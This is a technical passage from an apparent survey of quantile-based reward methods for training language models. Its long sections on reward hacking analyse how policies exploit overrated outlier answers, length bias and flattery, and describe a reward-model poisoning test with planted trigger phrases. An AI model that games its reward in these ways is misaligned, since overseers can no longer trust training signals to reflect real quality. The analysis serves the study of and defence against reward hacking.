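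A short calculation explains the first result. The true quantiles of reference answers are uniform, so their variance is 1/12. Counting with k samples adds noise with an average variance of 1/(6k). The share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between answers is therefore

(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/(6k)) = k/(k + 2).

With k reference samples, the share of variation in the reward that is not due to chance is one third for k = 1, 60% for k = 3, 91% for k = 20 and 98% for k = 100. Increasing k from 3 to 20 removes most of the noise, while increasing it from 20 to 100 changes little.

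Matrenok and colleagues explain the second result by pointing out that good answers lie in the sparse upper tail of the reference distribution, where extra samples add little information. An answer that beats nearly all reference answers gets an estimate of 1 whether it is compared with one reference answer or three. The absolute error is also smaller in the upper tail. By the variance formula, an answer at quantile 0.91 needs a third as many samples as one at the median for the same standard deviation.

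This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the training answers were probably not in the tail. Magpie-Air contains the best and the worst of five answers to each prompt. In the preference dataset described earlier, the rejected answers had a mean quantile of 0.45, close to the middle, where counting is noisiest. Even so, a single comparison is informative on average. A preferred answer beats a random reference answer 91% of the time, while a rejected answer does so 45% of the time, and a network trained on tens of thousands of prompts can learn that difference. When the pair consists of two random answers from the reference policy, the corresponding figures are 67% and 33%, which is a smaller gap.

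The advantage of the stronger model's answers at low β also has little to do with quantiles. The paper's main comparison includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns only which of two answers is better and needs no reference samples. The table shows the Llama model's average test reward on the two chat datasets. The last column gives a range because the reference answers came in two versions, one with random pairs and one with the best and worst of six.

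| Dataset and method | Before training | Dataset answers | Reference policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air, QRPO with 1 reference sample | 0.152 | 0.188 | 0.179–0.180 |
| Magpie-Air, DPO | 0.152 | 0.190 | 0.176–0.180 |
| UltraFeedback, QRPO with 3 reference samples | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 0.129 | 0.145 | 0.149 |

The better source of training answers is the same for both methods on each dataset. On UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models of uneven quality, the reference policy's answers work better. A team should therefore choose the source by the quality of its answers, then set k, the number of reference samples, to one to three for answers from a clearly stronger model or around 20 for answers from the reference policy.

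The evidence for these numbers comes from one model, one dataset and one reward model. The error bars in the scaling experiment also understate the uncertainty, because Matrenok and colleagues sampled from each trained model three times but lacked the resources to repeat the training runs.

### J-BOND's reward from two samples

J-BOND is at the other extreme among online methods. Each time it visits a prompt, it generates three answers, one from the policy being trained and two from a reference policy that follows it during the run. It fine-tunes on the better of the two reference answers and uses both to determine the reward.

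With two samples, the counted quantile can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so Sessa and colleagues replaced its logarithm with the fixed penalty described earlier. Let α be the reward of an answer that scores below both reference answers, with zero for all others. If the answer has quantile p, each reference answer beats it with probability 1 − p, so both do with probability (1 − p)². The average reward is

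α · (1 − p)².

α was chosen so that this average equals log p for a median answer. This requires α/4 = log(1/2), so α = −4 · log 2 = −log 16, or about −2.77. The two functions also agree at p = 1, where both are zero, and at about p = 0.11.

| Quantile p | log p | Average J-BOND reward | Standard deviation | Slope of log p | Slope of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.25 | 1.09 | 10 | 5.0 |
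| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 | 1.38 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.20 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.17 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.0003 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

On average the reward follows the logarithm closely over most of the scale, but a single reward is very noisy. At the median, its standard deviation is 1.20, nearly five times that of the log-quantile estimated from 16 samples. Training has to average out this noise over many prompts and steps.

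The slope of the average J-BOND reward is 2 · log 16 · (1 − p), which falls to zero at p = 1, while the slope of log p falls only to 1. Raising an answer from quantile 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.095 to the log-quantile but only 0.027 to the average J-BOND reward, so the method barely rewards further improvement near the top.

For one round of best-of-2, this flatness hardly matters. With β = 1, the optimal policy for the average J-BOND reward has a win rate of 0.68 and a divergence of 0.21, compared with 0.67 and 0.19 for exact best-of-2. It would become a problem if the policy kept improving against a fixed reference. A policy equivalent to best-of-n loses to both samples with probability 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)). This is 1/3 for the reference policy and 1/6 for best-of-2, but only 2% for best-of-8, where the other 98% of answers all get the same reward.

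J-BOND avoids this by moving the reference policy's weights a small fraction of the way towards the trained policy's weights after every step (2% in the main experiments). On Gemma 7B, this increased reward as much as replacing the reference every 50 steps, with clearly less divergence from the original model. The share of penalised answers is a simple check on such a run. It starts at about a third, and if it falls well below a sixth, the reference is following too slowly.

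Another way to use two samples is the series estimate of log p described earlier, which gives −1.5 if the answer loses to both, −0.5 if it beats one and 0 if it beats both. Its average has a slope of 1 at the top, and its standard deviation at the median is 0.54, less than half of J-BOND's. But Sessa and colleagues saw no gain from giving a separate reward for beating only one sample, so the advantage may be small in practice.

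### When the policy beats every reference sample

All quantile estimates based on counting reference samples eventually saturate, and J-BOND's does so early. An answer that beats all k reference samples gets an estimate of 1, and no better answer can get more. A run is saturated when most of the policy's answers beat all k samples.

How often this happens has a simple formula. A best-of-n answer is the best of n reference draws, and it beats all k reference samples if the best of the n + k draws together is among the n. Every draw is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is

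n/(n + k).

| Policy equivalent to | k = 2 | k = 16 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (n = 1) | 33% | 6% | 1% |
| Best-of-4 | 67% | 20% | 4% |
| Best-of-8 | 80% | 33% | 7% |
| Best-of-16 | 89% | 50% | 14% |
| Best-of-64 | 97% | 80% | 39% |

With 16 reference samples, a third of the answers from a perfect best-of-8 policy receive the top reward. For a perfect best-of-64 policy, the share is 80%, so the reward cannot be used to rank most of its answers against each other.

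Saturation affects fresh and stored samples differently. With fresh samples, an answer at quantile 0.995 still has a higher average reward than one at 0.99 because it loses less often, but the difference shows up only in rare losses. With stored samples, two answers that both beat the whole set get the same reward. However small β is, the most the optimal policy for k stored samples can do is produce only answers above the best of them, in the same proportions as the reference policy. Its average true quantile is therefore at most (2k + 1)/(2k + 2), the same as for best-of-(2k + 1). With 16 stored samples, the limit is the win rate of best-of-33. A real network may exceed this limit somewhat by generalizing across prompts, since the best stored score is high on some prompts and low on others.

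Saturation appears in the training logs as an average quantile close to 1, a growing share of estimates that are exactly 1, and a shrinking spread of rewards within each batch. The average raw score may then rise or fall with hardly any effect on the training reward. When every answer to a prompt has the top quantile, only the KL penalty distinguishes between them.

A reward curve can flatten because of saturation or because the policy has reached its best-of-n target. In the summarisation experiments by Sessa and colleagues, the reward levelled off sooner for smaller n, as expected if the policy had reached its target. The share of top estimates helps to tell the two cases apart. For a run that aims at best-of-8 with 16 samples, it should settle near 33%. If it settles at 60%, the policy has moved about as far as best-of-24, since n = k · s/(1 − s) for a share s. With stored samples, the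 policy may instead have learned to exploit prompts whose stored answers happened to be weak. Drawing new reference samples for a few hundred training prompts would reveal this, because the share would drop.

One remedy is to draw more samples. Keeping the share of top estimates at 10% takes 72 samples per prompt for best-of-8 and 576 for best-of-64. For the 64,000 prompts in the earlier example, best-of-64 would take 37 million samples.

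Updating the reference policy takes fewer samples. Matrenok and colleagues recommend it when the policy has improved far beyond the reference and the quantiles have become less informative. If a team makes the best-of-8 policy the new reference and draws 16 samples per prompt from it, the share of top estimates falls from 33% back to 6%. A second round of best-of-8 then reaches best-of-64. The two rounds use 32 samples per prompt in total and keep the share at or below 33%, while a single round to best-of-64 would need 128 to do the same.

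Each update to the reference multiplies n, and with it the limit on how much likelier a reward outlier can become. The KL penalty also measures distance from the latest reference, so it no longer holds the policy near the original model. A team that updates its reference should therefore keep a set of scores from the original model and track the policy's quantile and divergence against that model as well.

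## Whether rank rewards resist exploitation of reward outliers

Reward hacking occurs when a policy's scores rise during training because it has found answers that the reward model overrates, while the answers get no better. Two of the papers that introduced best-of-n distillation suggest that quantile rewards will reduce it. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile reward is more robust than the raw reward because it depends only on rank and because the logarithm is concave, which discourages bad answers more than it encourages the very best ones. Amini and colleagues suggest more cautiously that their objective may be less sensitive to outliers because it uses only the order of the scores. Both arguments rest on the form of the objective, so a calculation can test much of the reasoning before any experiment.

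### A prompt with one flawed answer in a hundred

Suppose 1% of the reference answers to a prompt contain a flaw that the reward model wrongly rewards, and each of these answers scores 10. The scores of the other 99% follow a standard normal distribution, so practically none exceeds 5.

With the raw reward and β = 1, the optimal policy weights each answer by e^r. The flawed answers have a total weight of 0.01 · e^10 = 220. The average of e^r over a standard normal distribution is e^(1/2), so the ordinary answers total 0.99 · 1.65 = 1.63. The flawed answers therefore make up 220/(220 + 1.63), or 99%, of the policy's output. This β is not unusually low, since on the same prompt without the flawed answers it gives a win rate of 76% and a divergence of 0.50, both only slightly higher than for best-of-3.

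Best-of-n returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of its n draws is flawed. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 3% for best-of-3. The table gives the probability for larger n, along with the average true quality of the output. The average is calculated by assuming that an ordinary answer's true quality equals its score and a flawed answer's true quality is −3.

| Policy | Share of flawed answers | Average true quality |
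|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | −0.03 |
| Best-of-4 | 4% | 0.87 |
| Best-of-8 | 8% | 1.08 |
| Best-of-16 | 15% | 1.06 |
| Best-of-64 | 47% | −0.19 |
| Best-of-256 | 92% | −2.56 |
| Raw reward, β = 1 | 99% | −2.97 |
| Raw reward, β = 3.46 | 15% | −0.20 |

A stronger KL penalty can also limit flawed answers under the raw reward, but it limits good ones too. At β = 3.46, the policy produces flawed answers as often as best-of-16 does. On a prompt without flawed answers, however, it wins only 58% of comparisons with the reference policy, while best-of-16 wins 94%.

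If the flawed answers scored 1,000 instead of 10, best-of-n would select them just as often. The raw-reward policy would need a β of about 350 to keep the flawed share at 15%, and at that strength it would hardly differ from the reference policy on any other prompt. A β of 10 would seem safe to a team whose worst outlier scored 10, since it gives a flawed share of 2.7%, but on a prompt with outliers at 1,000 the policy would still produce flawed answers almost every time.

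Ranks do less well against small errors. If the flawed answers score only 1, their share is 1.6% under the raw reward at β = 1 and 2.1% under best-of-3. This is a mild case of the noise amplification described earlier.

### The upper limit on the density ratio

The protection in the example holds for any set of flawed answers. Let ε be the share of reference answers that belong to the set. Best-of-n can only return a flawed answer if it draws one, so the flawed share of its output is at most

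1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ nε.

The proof holds for any scores, even if some answers are repeated. The density ratio gives the same limit. In the exact formula, p(y)^(n−1) is at most 1 and the correction factor C(y) is at most n, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely.

The flawed share reaches 1 − (1 − ε)^n only if the flawed answers rank above all others. If they occupy the quantiles from a to a + ε, their share is (a + ε)^n − a^n. For example, if 1% of answers are flawed and fall between quantiles 0.90 and 0.91, they make up 3.6% of the output of best-of-16, compared with 15% if they rank at the top.

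The KL penalty alone doesn't provide this limit. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 from the reference policy. Another policy with the same divergence could produce flawed answers 55% of the time, because raising the probability of one rare group of answers adds little divergence. Even a policy that produced only flawed answers would have a divergence of just log 100, or 4.6. At β = 1, its penalty would be 4.6 points of reward, less than the roughly 10 points that a flawed answer gains.

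The limit depends on the function Φ as well as the use of ranks. The next table compares several rewards on the example prompt, with β set so that each optimal policy has a divergence of about 1.30.

| Reward | β | Share of flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 2.3 | 42% |
| Inverse normal of the quantile | 0.62 | 24% |
| e^(10u) | 4,700 | 22% |
| Plain quantile | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Log-quantile (best-of-9) | 0.125 | 8.6% |

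All four quantile rewards are invariant to monotone rescaling, so their results would be the same if the outliers had rewards of 1,000. Their results still differ widely from one another. The inverse normal distribution function, which has no upper bound, gives the flawed answers more than twice the share that the plain quantile does. The function e^(10u) is bounded but very steep near the top, where the flawed answers are.

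These results support only part of the conjecture by Sessa and colleagues. The concave logarithm does better than the plain quantile, which is linear, but by less than one percentage point. Most of the protection comes from ignoring score size and from using a reward that isn't steep near quantile 1.

For teams that follow Balashankar and colleagues in tuning the policy for best-of-4 use, e^(10u) is designed to win more comparisons, but it leaves the service more exposed to a faulty reward model than the plain quantile does. Selecting among four answers with the same reward model exploits the same flaw again. If 22% of the answers from the e^(10u) policy are flawed, the best of four is flawed 63% of the time, compared with 33% for the plain quantile at the same divergence.

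### Where the limit stops helping

Flawed answers that rank first still come to dominate the output as n grows. If 1% of sampled answers are flawed in this way (ε = 1%), half the output of best-of-69 is flawed. To keep the flawed share below 10%, n can be at most 10 when ε is 1%, and about 105 when ε is 0.1%. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually over-optimises the reward.

The limit also does little against common flaws. If a fifth of reference answers have a style that the reward model always ranks first, best-of-16 produces that style 97% of the time. Excessive length and flattery may well be such flaws, since an ordinary instruction-tuned model often produces them.

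Some published settings use too little regularisation for the limit on the density ratio to matter. With the plain quantile, this ratio can reach about 1/β. In the scaling experiment by Matrenok and colleagues, the highest reward came at β = 0.003, which allows a ratio of about 330. An outlier that appears in 1% of reference answers would then make up 96% of the optimal policy's output. Their runs probably ended well short of that optimum, so any protection came from the limited training rather than from the quantile.

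Each update to the reference policy also raises the limit. With repeated rounds of best-of-2, the share of flawed answers grows from 1% to 15% after four rounds and 92% after eight. The quantile and the KL penalty look normal in every round because both are measured against a policy that already produces the flaw. GRPO variants that rank answers within a group from the current policy have this problem to a greater degree, since their basis for comparison changes at every step. Only a penalty for diverging from the original model can then hold the flawed share down.

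The limit holds only for the optimal policy, so a trained network can exceed it. At the optimum for the log-quantile reward, the quantity log p(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every answer. If a flawed answer's density ratio rises above n, this quantity falls below average and training pushes the answer back down, but only weakly. For n = 16, doubling the ratio from 16 to 32 lowers the quantity by 0.046, while moving an answer from quantile 0.9 to 1 raises it by 0.105.

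What a network learns on some prompts also affects its answers to others. Suppose an overrated phrase appears in 1% of reference answers to some prompts and in one in a million answers to the rest. Exact best-of-16 would use it in 15% of answers to the first group and almost never elsewhere. A network may instead learn to use the phrase everywhere. If it uses the phrase in a tenth of its answers to the second group, the KL penalty is log(100,000)/15, or 0.77, for each answer that contains it. The log-quantile gain from moving an answer from the median to the top is about the same, so the penalty may not stop the phrase from spreading to these prompts.

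Rank rewards saturate, however, so an answer that beats all k reference samples earns nothing extra for beating them by a very large margin.

### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

The rise and fall of true quality in the first table is a general pattern. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse best-of-n when the reward model r̂ differs from a true reward r*. They assume that both rewards lie between 0 and some maximum. Their measure of the reward model's error on a prompt is the mean squared error over reference answers,

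ε_RM² = E_ref[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²].

The results also depend on coverage, which describes how likely the reference policy is to produce the answers of a better policy π*. Average coverage is the mean density ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers from π*, and uniform coverage is the largest value of this ratio. Lower values are better for both.

Huang and colleagues first prove a limit that applies to every selection method, no matter how many samples it draws. For any coverage value C of at least 16 that the reference policy permits, there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error ε_RM², and a better policy with average coverage of at most C such that the method falls short of that policy by at least ¼ · √(C · ε_RM²). At C = 16, this lower bound equals the reward model's root-mean-square error.

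They then show that best-of-n can reach the optimal guarantee under uniform coverage if n is well chosen. Beyond a critical n, its performance provably degrades. Under average coverage alone, no choice of n reaches the best achievable guarantee. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high.

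A short derivation shows how the density ratio enters. The average amount by which the reward model overrates a policy's answers equals the average of (π/π_ref) · (r̂ − r*) over reference answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √C · ε_RM, where C is the policy's own average density ratio. For best-of-n,

C = ∫₀¹ (n · u^(n−1))² du = n²/(2n − 1),

which is close to n/2. The possible overrating therefore grows roughly with the square root of n.

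In the example prompt, 1% of answers are overrated by 13 points, so the root-mean-square error is 1.3. (Normally distributed scores have no maximum, but cutting them off at ±5 would make no visible difference.) Best-of-16 has C = 8.3, so the bound is 3.7, while the actual overrating is 1.9. The raw-reward policy at β = 1 has C = 98.5, so the bound is 12.9, and the actual overrating is also 12.9 to one decimal place.

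The mean squared error can change even when the ranking doesn't. Raising the flawed scores to 1,000 multiplies ε_RM by 77, but best-of-n still returns the same answers. Because best-of-n gives the same output for every monotone rescaling of r̂, its guarantee also holds with the error of the rescaling closest to r*. This argument doesn't apply to a raw-reward policy, because rescaling changes the policy. This is the clearest theoretical advantage of ranks, but it applies only to errors in the size of the scores.

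Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-n that penalises the χ² divergence, which equals the average density ratio C minus 1. A policy that produces only the flawed answers in the example has a KL divergence of 4.6 but a χ² divergence of 99, so the χ² penalty penalises it much more heavily. The method uses rejection sampling at inference, and its performance provably doesn't degrade as the number of samples grows. In the GSM8K experiment, its performance levelled off, whereas that of best-of-n declined.

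Sriraman and Block later proved that properly tuned best-of-n is optimal, but they measured success by win rate instead of expected true reward. Both analyses still require a suitable n, which is harder to arrange after distillation. A team that samples at inference can lower n when it finds a problem, or use a different n for each prompt. A distilled policy has one β built into its weights, and the team has to retrain to change it.

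### The poisoned-phrase test

To support their claim that calibration reduces reward hacking, Balashankar and colleagues added a fixed phrase to the start of the preferred answers in their reward models' training data. The phrase was "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in the harmlessness data and "Sure" in the helpfulness data. They then tested the models on pairs where the phrase was on the answer that judges had not preferred, so a model that had learned to reward the phrase would score the wrong answer higher. The calibrated reward models stayed much more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

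The experiment measured how accurately the reward models ordered pairs. It did not train a policy against them, so it can't show whether a policy would exploit the phrase less.

An exact quantile transform could not have produced the gap either, because it keeps the answers in the same order, even where that order is wrong. The same is true of the approximate calibration that Balashankar and colleagues use in their main experiments. It raises each score r to the power c = log 0.5/log r_median, where r_median is the median score of the reference answers for that prompt. For scores between 0 and 1, c is positive, so r^c preserves the order. Counting with few reference samples could turn some wrong orders into ties, but it could not reverse them.

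This result arises because, as the paper notes, the calibrated model in this test was trained with a pointwise loss instead of the median-based method. A pointwise loss fits a target score for each answer separately, whereas the usual Bradley–Terry loss fits the difference between two answers' scores. Training with a new loss can change the order of answers. The result may be a reason to study pointwise losses for reward models, but it isn't evidence about quantile rewards in policy training.

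A direct test could use the poisoned reward model to train one policy on the raw scores and another on their quantiles, then compare how often each begins an answer with "Sure" against the rate for exact best-of-8. If 2% of reference answers begin with "Sure" and the reward model ranks them above all others, that rate is 15%.

### Length bias in QRPO

A result on answer length also seems to favour quantiles. Reward models often score longer answers higher, and policies trained on those scores become wordy. Matrenok and colleagues examined this in the best Llama model from each of four methods, all trained on Magpie-Air. They compared each answer's length, in standard deviations, with the lengths of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. They then checked whether longer answers had a higher implicit reward, β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the reward for which the trained policy would be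 optimal.

Longer answers had higher implicit rewards under DPO. The same trend appeared under SimPO, a preference method that divides an answer's log-probability by its length, although SimPO's answers were shorter overall. QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. REBEL trains on pairs of answers and fits the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their raw rewards. It uses no quantiles, so ranks cannot explain why both methods have low length bias.

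Matrenok and colleagues credit the reward model, ArmoRM, whose developers trained it to counteract length bias. They conjecture that QRPO and REBEL keep this correction by using ArmoRM's scores, and that DPO and SimPO lose it by reducing the scores to preferences.

That conjecture does not easily explain QRPO's results on Magpie-Air. QRPO used one reference sample per prompt there, so each training answer had an estimated quantile of either 0 or 1. Such a quantile is also a yes-or-no comparison based on ArmoRM's scores, but the length bias did not return. The regression loss that QRPO and REBEL share may matter more than the form of the reward. Training QRPO and DPO on the same comparisons, at the same divergence, would help separate these explanations.

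Length bias is in any case a different problem from reward outliers, because it is usually a modest preference spread over many answers.

### Bounded rewards in PPO

Experiments with other bounded rewards offer more direct evidence about policies. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare several transforms of the reward in PPO. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives an answer y the reward

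(1/M) · Σ σ(r(y) − r(y_m)),

where y₁, …, y_M are answers from the reference policy and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers y to one reference answer.

PAR is a smoothed quantile. Replacing its sigmoid with a step from 0 to 1 gives the counted quantile, as does multiplying all scores by a very large number. In the running example with eight reference answers, the candidate at 1.0 has a quantile of 0.75 but a PAR reward of 0.58, because it beats many of the reference answers only narrowly. An answer scoring 10 would get 0.994, and one scoring 1,000 would get 1.000. PAR therefore limits outliers almost as tightly as ranks do, while still giving similar rewards to answers with similar scores. Unlike ranks, however, PAR rewards change when the reward model's scores are rescaled.

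The main comparison used Gemma2-2B and prompts from UltraFeedback. After each model had trained for one pass over the data, DeepSeek-V3 judged it against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and scored it on MT-Bench. The table shows the reward transforms.

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
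| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Score standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one running deviation from the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the win rate collapsed. PAR and min–max rescaling largely prevented this. In a separate run, capping the raw score at a fixed value also helped, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

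Clipping failed even though it keeps the reward within a narrow range. Its limits are the running mean plus or minus one running standard deviation, so they can rise with the policy's scores. The clipped reward then keeps favoring higher scores, much as a quantile does when its reference policy moves. Min–max limits also move, but each record score widens the range and shrinks the differences between all other rewards, which in effect strengthens the KL penalty. These explanations fit the results, but the comparison didn't isolate them.

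Of the rewards in the table, the log-sigmoid is the most similar to the log-quantile. It is concave, with an upper bound of zero and no lower bound. Fu and colleagues found that the win rate still fell during training with the log-sigmoid, though far less than with the raw score. This is weak evidence against the idea that concavity protects a policy. It is also indirect, because for poor answers the log-sigmoid follows the raw score almost linearly, while the log-quantile depends only on their rank.

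The comparison does not include a quantile reward. It also uses the same KL coefficient, 0.005, for rewards on very different scales. Two PAR rewards can't differ by more than 1, while raw scores can differ by many points, so the same coefficient restrains the PAR policy more. Some of PAR's advantage may come from this stronger effective penalty, as the improvement from a higher KL coefficient on the raw score suggests.

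The optimal policy can't explain PAR's success at this coefficient. For a general reward between 0 and 1, the density ratio can be as high as e^(1/β), which is e^200 at β = 0.005. A plain quantile reward is uniform under the reference policy, which lowers the limit to about 1/β, or 200. Even so, an outlier with a reference share of 1% would make up 86% of the optimal policy's output. PAR must therefore have helped during training, by slowing or steadying it.

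Fu and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. In further tests on Anthropic's helpfulness data, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed with the raw reward but stayed stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse with either reward. Under GRPO, which has no critic, PAR made less difference. PAR also did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly kept runs near their best for longer, which gave the team more time to stop them.

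This suggests that the benefit of quantile rewards will depend on the algorithm. Variational best-of-n uses PPO, and a reward with a fixed scale could make its critic steadier. But its log-quantile has no lower bound, so a poor answer can still produce a large negative reward unless it is clamped. BOND uses a policy gradient with a batch average instead of a critic, and QRPO uses regression, so neither would benefit in this way.

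### What a decisive test would hold fixed

A direct test would be to plant a flaw of known frequency and effect in the reward model. An engineer could choose a harmless phrase that appears in about 1% of reference answers and add a fixed bonus to the score of any answer that contains it. Counting the phrase in the trained policy's output then measures exploitation without a judge. A separate evaluation, ideally by people, should measure quality, because a policy can avoid the phrase and still get worse.

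The comparison should vary only the transform, keeping the reward model, reference policy, prompts, training algorithm and number of generated answers the same. Useful candidates are the raw score, the raw score with a fixed ceiling, PAR, the plain quantile and the log-quantile. Each needs several values of β so that policies can be matched by their divergence from the reference policy. Using one β for every transform would repeat the problem of unequal penalties. Repeating each run with several random seeds is also important because collapse can begin suddenly.

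Varying the bonus would test the central claim. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 should change the raw-reward runs but not the quantile runs, because answers with the phrase stay at the top of the ranking. A bonus of 1 would test the opposite case, in which ranks may exaggerate a small error. The engineer should also vary how common the phrase is, because the exact best-of-n share, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, gives a prediction for each case. With ε = 1% and n = 16, it predicts 15%, and 1,000 answers to different prompts would measure the share to within about two percentage points.

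Best-of-n sampling on the same prompts would provide a baseline. If the distilled policy uses the phrase much more often than best-of-16 does, the excess comes from training rather than the objective. Testing on prompts where the reference policy almost never uses the phrase would show whether the flaw spreads between prompts. A final set of runs with a moving reference should compare the phrase's frequency with that of the original model, since it could rise gradually while staying close to the latest reference's.

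## Trained models compared: quantile rewards against raw rewards

Several groups have trained language models on quantile rewards and compared them with models trained in other ways. Most of these comparisons change the training algorithm, the data or the reference policy as well as the reward, and some use the same reward model to train the policies and to score them.

### Win rate under the training reward

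When the same reward model is used for training and judging, the win rate is the average quantile, so training on the plain quantile maximises the win rate directly. No policy trained on raw rewards can then have a higher win rate at the same divergence, even if the reward model is poor.

The two prompts used earlier to illustrate the KL penalty show how large this effect can be. Their scores follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The table compares the optimal policies for the raw score and the plain quantile, averaged over both prompts, with β chosen so that the two rewards give the same average divergence.

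| Reward | β | Average divergence | Win rate | Average gain in raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1.06 | 78% | 2.1 |
| Plain quantile | 0.13 | 1.06 | 87% | 1.7 |

The raw-reward policy changes mostly on the prompt with the wider spread of scores, where it already wins nearly every comparison. The quantile policy changes equally on both prompts, so it wins more often overall but gains less in score. Each policy leads on the measure in its own training objective. The quantile policy's nine-point lead in win rate would be just as large if the reward model's scores were random noise, so we can't tell from it which answers people would prefer.

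A separate judge removes this advantage only to the extent that its errors differ from the reward model's. The average raw score is another useful check, because in theory the raw-reward policy has the highest possible average at any given divergence. If a quantile-trained policy has a higher average at the same divergence, the raw-reward run must have stopped short of its optimum, so the quantile was easier to train on, at least with those settings.

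### PPO on raw and quantile rewards

Balashankar and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They trained PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, on helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts, running the same PPO algorithm on a reward model's raw scores and on calibrated scores. Their other baselines were BOND, BoNBoN and IPO, which learns from preference pairs and has the same optimal policy as the plain quantile reward. They varied β from 0.01 to 0.09 and plotted win rate against divergence, with the larger PaLM-2 M as the judge.

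Policies trained on the plain quantile had the best trade-off between win rate and divergence on both dialogue tasks. On summarisation, they were about level with the best alternatives. On helpfulness, they also got a higher average score from the judge at a given divergence, which makes the result more convincing because a quantile objective doesn't directly maximise an average score.

The judge is not fully independent of the reward model, since both belong to the same model family and were trained on the same preference datasets. Its choices matched human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs, in tasks where human raters often agree with one another less than 77% of the time. If its errors were random, they would roughly halve any real gap in win rate, so a ten-point gap would appear as about five points. Errors it shares with the reward model could instead widen the gap.

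The same range of β also gives different optimal divergences for the two rewards. With the plain quantile, they run from 1.4 to 3.6. With normally distributed raw scores that have a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, they would run from 2.5 to 200. Plotting against divergence corrects for this only where the curves overlap. At the weakest penalties, the divergence of a raw-reward run depends mostly on when training stops. The calibrated runs also used extra computation to generate and score 100 reference answers per prompt, which took about 29% of the total training time.

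It is also unclear how closely the calibrated scores matched true quantiles. The paper's algorithm counts how many of the 100 reference answers each answer beats, but its discussion of the harmlessness results describes calibrating on each prompt's median score. The median method appears to be the power transform described earlier, which keeps some information about the gaps between scores.

Much of the gain over raw-score PPO may come from putting all prompts on a common scale, which doesn't require ranks. Quantiles and GRPO's z-scores both do this, unlike raw scores, and the two methods nearly tied in the comparison described earlier, both coming close to best-of-n sampling. The small gains that Niu and colleagues got from replacing scores with ranks within GRPO fit this explanation.

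Amini and colleagues also used PPO for both rewards. In one experiment, they trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. They looked at the Pareto front, the runs for which no other run had both a better result and a lower divergence. The table shows each method's share of the front, first with win rate as the result and then with average reward.

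| Method | Share of front, win rate | Share of front, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| PPO on the raw reward | 4% | 33% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

The same classifier was used to train and score the policies. PPO on the raw reward does far better on average reward than on win rate, as expected from the calculation above. Variational best-of-n still makes up half the front on average reward, where the raw-reward policy should lead in theory, so the raw-reward runs were probably some way from their optimum. These shares are rough because they depend on how many settings were tried for each method and how they were spaced.

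In the summarisation experiment, Amini and colleagues trained the policies with a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and scored them with a separate 6.9-billion-parameter one. The training posts came from two relationship-advice forums on Reddit, and results were mostly similar on test posts from those forums and from others. At sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, variational best-of-n beat the supervised starting model clearly more often than raw-reward PPO did. At 0.75 and 1, the two methods beat it about equally often.

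The training objective describes a policy sampled at temperature 1, so the methods tied where the theory applies most directly. An advantage at lower temperatures could be useful, because many services sample that way. But the experiment used only one penalty strength for each method and compared them by temperature instead of divergence, so one policy may have moved further from the reference.

### Gains when the trained policy is sampled several times

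Balashankar and colleagues report their largest gains for policies that will be sampled more than once. For best-of-4 use, training on e^(10u), where u is the calibrated score, gave a win rate up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. For worst-of-4 use, training on −e^(−10u) raised the win rate by up to 5% on harmlessness. Each figure is the largest gap across all divergences.

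The gains on helpfulness and summarisation were larger with 32 samples than with four. The exponential rewards also did better under rewind-and-repeat, which keeps sampling until an answer's reward exceeds the reference policy's 85th percentile or it has drawn 32 answers. This suggests the benefit extends beyond the selection rule for which the functions were chosen.

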